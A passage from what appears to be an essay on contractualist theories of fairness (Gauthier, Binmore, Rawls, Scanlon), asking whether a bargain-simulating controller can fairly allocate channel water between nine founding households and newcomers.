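3. So an agreement shows that a rule is fair only if the starting point was fair.
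4. To judge the starting point, we need a standard of fairness that does not come from the agreement.

If the critics are right, agreement does not make a rule fair, and a controller that simulates bargains will only reproduce its engineers' assumptions.

Gauthier tried to avoid the circle by deriving morality from self-interest. People who keep agreements get more chances to cooperate, so keeping them is in their interest. But Gauthier also restricted the starting point, excluding advantages that people had gained by making others worse off. That restriction looks like a principle of fairness and needs its own defence. Without the restriction, bargaining tends to preserve existing inequalities of power. Binmore accepts something close to this as a description of what people regard as fair. In Le Pargneux's account of Binmore's theory, these views partly reflect historical accidents in who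 held power.

Rawls and Scanlon openly start from a moral premise, that people are free and equal. Their defenders can reply that this premise is weaker and less disputed than the conclusions. Households that disagree about how many units the newcomers should get may still agree that nobody's claim counts for less because they are weak or ill. A conclusion that seems plainly wrong is also a reason to reconsider the premise that led to it, and Rawls thought we should adjust both until they fit.

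This is a good answer to the charge that contractualism only repeats its assumptions, because getting from equality to a rule for the gates requires further argument. But it will not persuade someone who rejects the premise of equality. The nine may say that their families dug the channel and that people who arrive later have no equal claim to it. Contractualists can ask whether the nine would accept that principle in a valley where they were the newcomers, but the nine could consistently say yes.

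Engineers can at least avoid relying on a single starting point by calculating the result for several. As long as the newcomers can help with the silt, they get some water under all the terms in the table that give them a seat. The nine would therefore have to explain why the newcomers should have no seat to defend refusing them any water. How much they should get, from 1.5 to 10.5 units, still depends on what each side is entitled to if the talks fail.
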